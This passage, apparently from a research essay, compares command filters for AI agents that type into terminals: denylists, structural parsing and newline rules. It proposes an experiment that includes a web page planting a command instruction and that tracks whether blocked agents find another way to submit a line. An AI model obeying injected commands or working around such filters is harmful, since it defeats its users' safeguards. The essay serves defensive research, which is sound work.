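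Much of Bionic's benefit comes from sending any command its analyser doesn't recognise, such as an unfamiliar script, to the second stage for review. A denylist would permit any command its author forgot to block. Bionic loses this advantage if the user adds a broad entry, such as every Python command, to the safe list.

Structural parsing is harder to use in a typing tool, which may have only part of the line and may be typing into Python instead of bash. If only the agent uses the terminal, the software can parse the accumulated text when the agent asks to press Enter. In a terminal shared with the user, the safest response to an incomplete line is to refuse the text and direct the agent to the command tool, which can parse the complete command.

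### No direct test on simulated typing

Chen and Lin's study provides the strongest evidence here of how much denylists miss, but it tested rules for command tools rather than for simulated typing. Yang, Shayegani, Ding and their colleagues tested agents that work through a mouse and keyboard, but didn't compare typing tools with and without filters. Nous Research's guide to desktop control in Hermes lists the phrases that its typing action blocks, but gives no figures on how often the blocks prevent harm. None of these works reports a controlled test of filters on simulated typing, though one may exist.

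The results for command tools may not apply to typing tools. A phrase list in a typing tool has less information about the line, so it could perform worse than the denylists in Chen and Lin's study. A plain rule against newlines could prevent more accidents than any of those denylists.

In a useful test, researchers would give the same agent the same desktop tasks under several conditions: no filter, a newline rule, a phrase list, and a ban on typing in terminals. In some runs, focus would move to a terminal partway through. In others, a web page would contain an instruction to run a command. Researchers would count the unwanted commands that ran, the tasks the agent completed, and the harmless text each rule blocked. They would also need to record whether a blocked agent stopped, switched to the command tool, or found another way to submit the line.
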